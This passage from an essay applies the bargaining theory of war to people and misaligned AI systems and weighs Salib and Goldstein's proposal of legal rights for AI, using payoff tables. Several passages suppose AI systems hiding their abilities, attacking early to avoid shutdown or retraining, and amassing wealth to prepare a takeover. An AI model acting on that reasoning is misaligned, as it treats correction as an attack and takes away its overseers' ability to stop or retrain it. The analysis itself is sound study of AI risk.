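| Value to the AI systems | 0 | 60 |

A permanent deal that gave the AI systems 15 and people 85 would be better for both sides than fighting today. But in five years the AI systems could get 60 by fighting, so they would demand at least that much, and people would keep at most 40. People who foresaw this would do better to act now.

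As AI grows stronger, the AI systems are therefore the side that cannot credibly commit to how it will act later. This would be true even if they were completely open about their aims and those aims never changed. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

People could act now without anything like a war, by retraining the systems or shutting them down, which is legal and fairly easy while the systems are weak. But systems that expected this would have a reason to conceal their abilities, or to attack early despite poor odds.

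People also have a commitment problem while they are stronger than the AI systems. A company might promise a model that it will never retrain it, then change its mind when a better model comes along, and the old model would have no legal recourse. If AI progressed slowly, there might be a long period in which each side was strong enough to hold the other to a bargain, but an intelligence explosion could shorten that period to months.

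One remedy is to stop the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength, because it may then avoid an attack. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, which would work similarly. In the example, keeping people's chance of winning at 90% would make the 85–15 deal stable. Someone would still have to enforce the cap on every developer, including those in rival countries.

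Another remedy is to make promises easier to check. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, as one way AI systems might make their commitments verifiable. Developers could also try to train systems that want to keep their word, but if they could do that reliably, they would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

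### Legal rights for AI systems

A different approach is to make peace worth more to the AI systems. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Companies already have these rights. Barnett (2024) shared an earlier version online and wrote that it matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

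Salib and Goldstein start with a game between people and misaligned AI systems under present law. Shutting the systems down or retraining them counts as an attack by people. Each cell lists the AI systems' payoff first and people's second.

| | **People leave the AI alone** | **People attack** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI leaves people alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

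This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI systems with punishment doesn't deter them, because they already expect to be shut down. A contract not to fight wouldn't prevent a conflict either, because the losing side would have little ability to enforce it in court.

A right not to be deleted sounds more promising, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile. It takes something from people and gives it to the AI systems, so people would be tempted to revoke the right. It also works only with some payoffs. If the reward for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, any concession large enough to satisfy the AI systems would leave people no better off than if they had left the systems alone.

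Trade can benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Both sides then have a reason to keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower value of later benefits, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discount is small. If every trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total would be

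$$\frac{3}{0.001} = 3{,}000,$$

and trade would never be worth as much as an attack. The chance of a breakdown has to be below 0.06% per trade. That may be realistic for systems that make thousands of trades a day, but less so if a new government could repeal their rights after the next election.

Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two arguments. In Carlsmith's framework it makes takeover more attractive, because seizing power takes time. In Salib and Goldstein's game it favours peace, because trade brings gains gradually, while an attack brings them at once. A very patient AI system might be an excellent trading partner or especially dangerous, depending on whether it expected trade with people to remain valuable.

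Trade also doesn't remove the danger of a war that neither side wants. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks still gets nothing, whereas it would get 1,000 by attacking too. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, and an AI system thinks people will keep the peace with probability $q$. It should trade only if

$$6{,}000q > 5{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.5.$$

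If trade were worth 14,000, a 10% chance of peace would be enough. So rights might turn the prisoner's dilemma into something more like the stag hunt that AI allies could face.

Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the great powers of Europe traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war, and all these cases involve people who needed roughly the same things to live.

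### Objections to giving AI systems rights

Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer the concern that AI systems may eventually have no use for human workers. Suppose an AI system can inspect a building in one hour and a person needs five. If the system can earn more by designing chips for that hour than the person charges for the inspection, it gains by paying the person to do it.

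The principle of comparative advantage shows that some trade between people and an AI system would be worthwhile, but not that the pay would cover a person's food. The system's time is scarce only while computing power is scarce. With enough computing power, it could run another copy of itself to do a job such as inspecting a building. Horses could still pull things in 1960, but the United States had only about 3 million horses and mules by then, down from more than 25 million around 1915. Unlike horses, people own land and shares, and could live off that property if the law continued to protect it.

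AI systems might also earn less than Barnett expects. If developers can train competing models and run many copies of each, competition could push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of the electricity and computers. AI systems would then gain little from a right to keep their wages, because the wages would barely cover the cost of running them. In the first example, living lawfully would be worth closer to 10 than to 60.

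If the systems did become rich, they could use their money to prepare for a takeover. For example, they could openly rent the kind of headquarters that Karnofsky imagined them hiding. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. Fines could deter much misconduct by a system that courts could still control, but they would not deter a system that expected to abolish the courts.

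The rights would also limit what developers could do about misalignment. If a system could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it, a company would find it harder to shut down a model it had begun to distrust. Granting rights too early could weaken developers' ability to shut models down before that was necessary, while waiting too long could leave the systems with strong reasons to attack. The right time would be hard to recognise, because nobody can reliably measure how misaligned a model is or how close it is to being able to win.

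Salib and Goldstein intend their proposal for AI systems of roughly human ability, with a wide margin above or below. Far stronger systems might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Goldstein also excludes such systems from the theory of war, which does not apply to a person stepping on an anthill. One reader of a forum post introducing *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that negotiating with humans looked like "a small part of the ants' survival problem".

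### Laws that the strong no longer need

Barnett expects the law to protect people even once they are much weaker than AI systems. The systems would want stable property rights for their dealings with one another, and if a court let them seize people's wealth, each system might be the next to lose its own. Human societies offer some support for this. Rich countries don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although most people of that age no longer work and could do little to resist.

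The obvious reply is that laws last only while the strong need them. The Cherokee in Georgia had treaties with the United States and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. Georgia distributed the land to settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 the US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee out. The settlers continued to respect property rights among themselves, and they didn't fear for their own land because everyone knew which group the state was dispossessing. AI systems could distinguish themselves from people just as easily.

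Old people have more protection partly because the young have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems might have a similar interest, since newer models will overtake them too. But a law that protected only outdated AI systems would be enough for that. And if AI systems learned to merge, as Dai suggests, they might not need property law.

People could make their property harder to separate from that of AI systems. For instance, if pension funds and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, cancelling the funds' shares might also disrupt the systems' investments. The systems would then have more to lose by taking people's wealth, though a capable enough coalition could probably still find a way to take it.

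Luxembourg relies on Germany's interest in trade and on allies that have promised to defend it. People would likewise be safer if some AI systems were willing and able to enforce the law against other AI systems.
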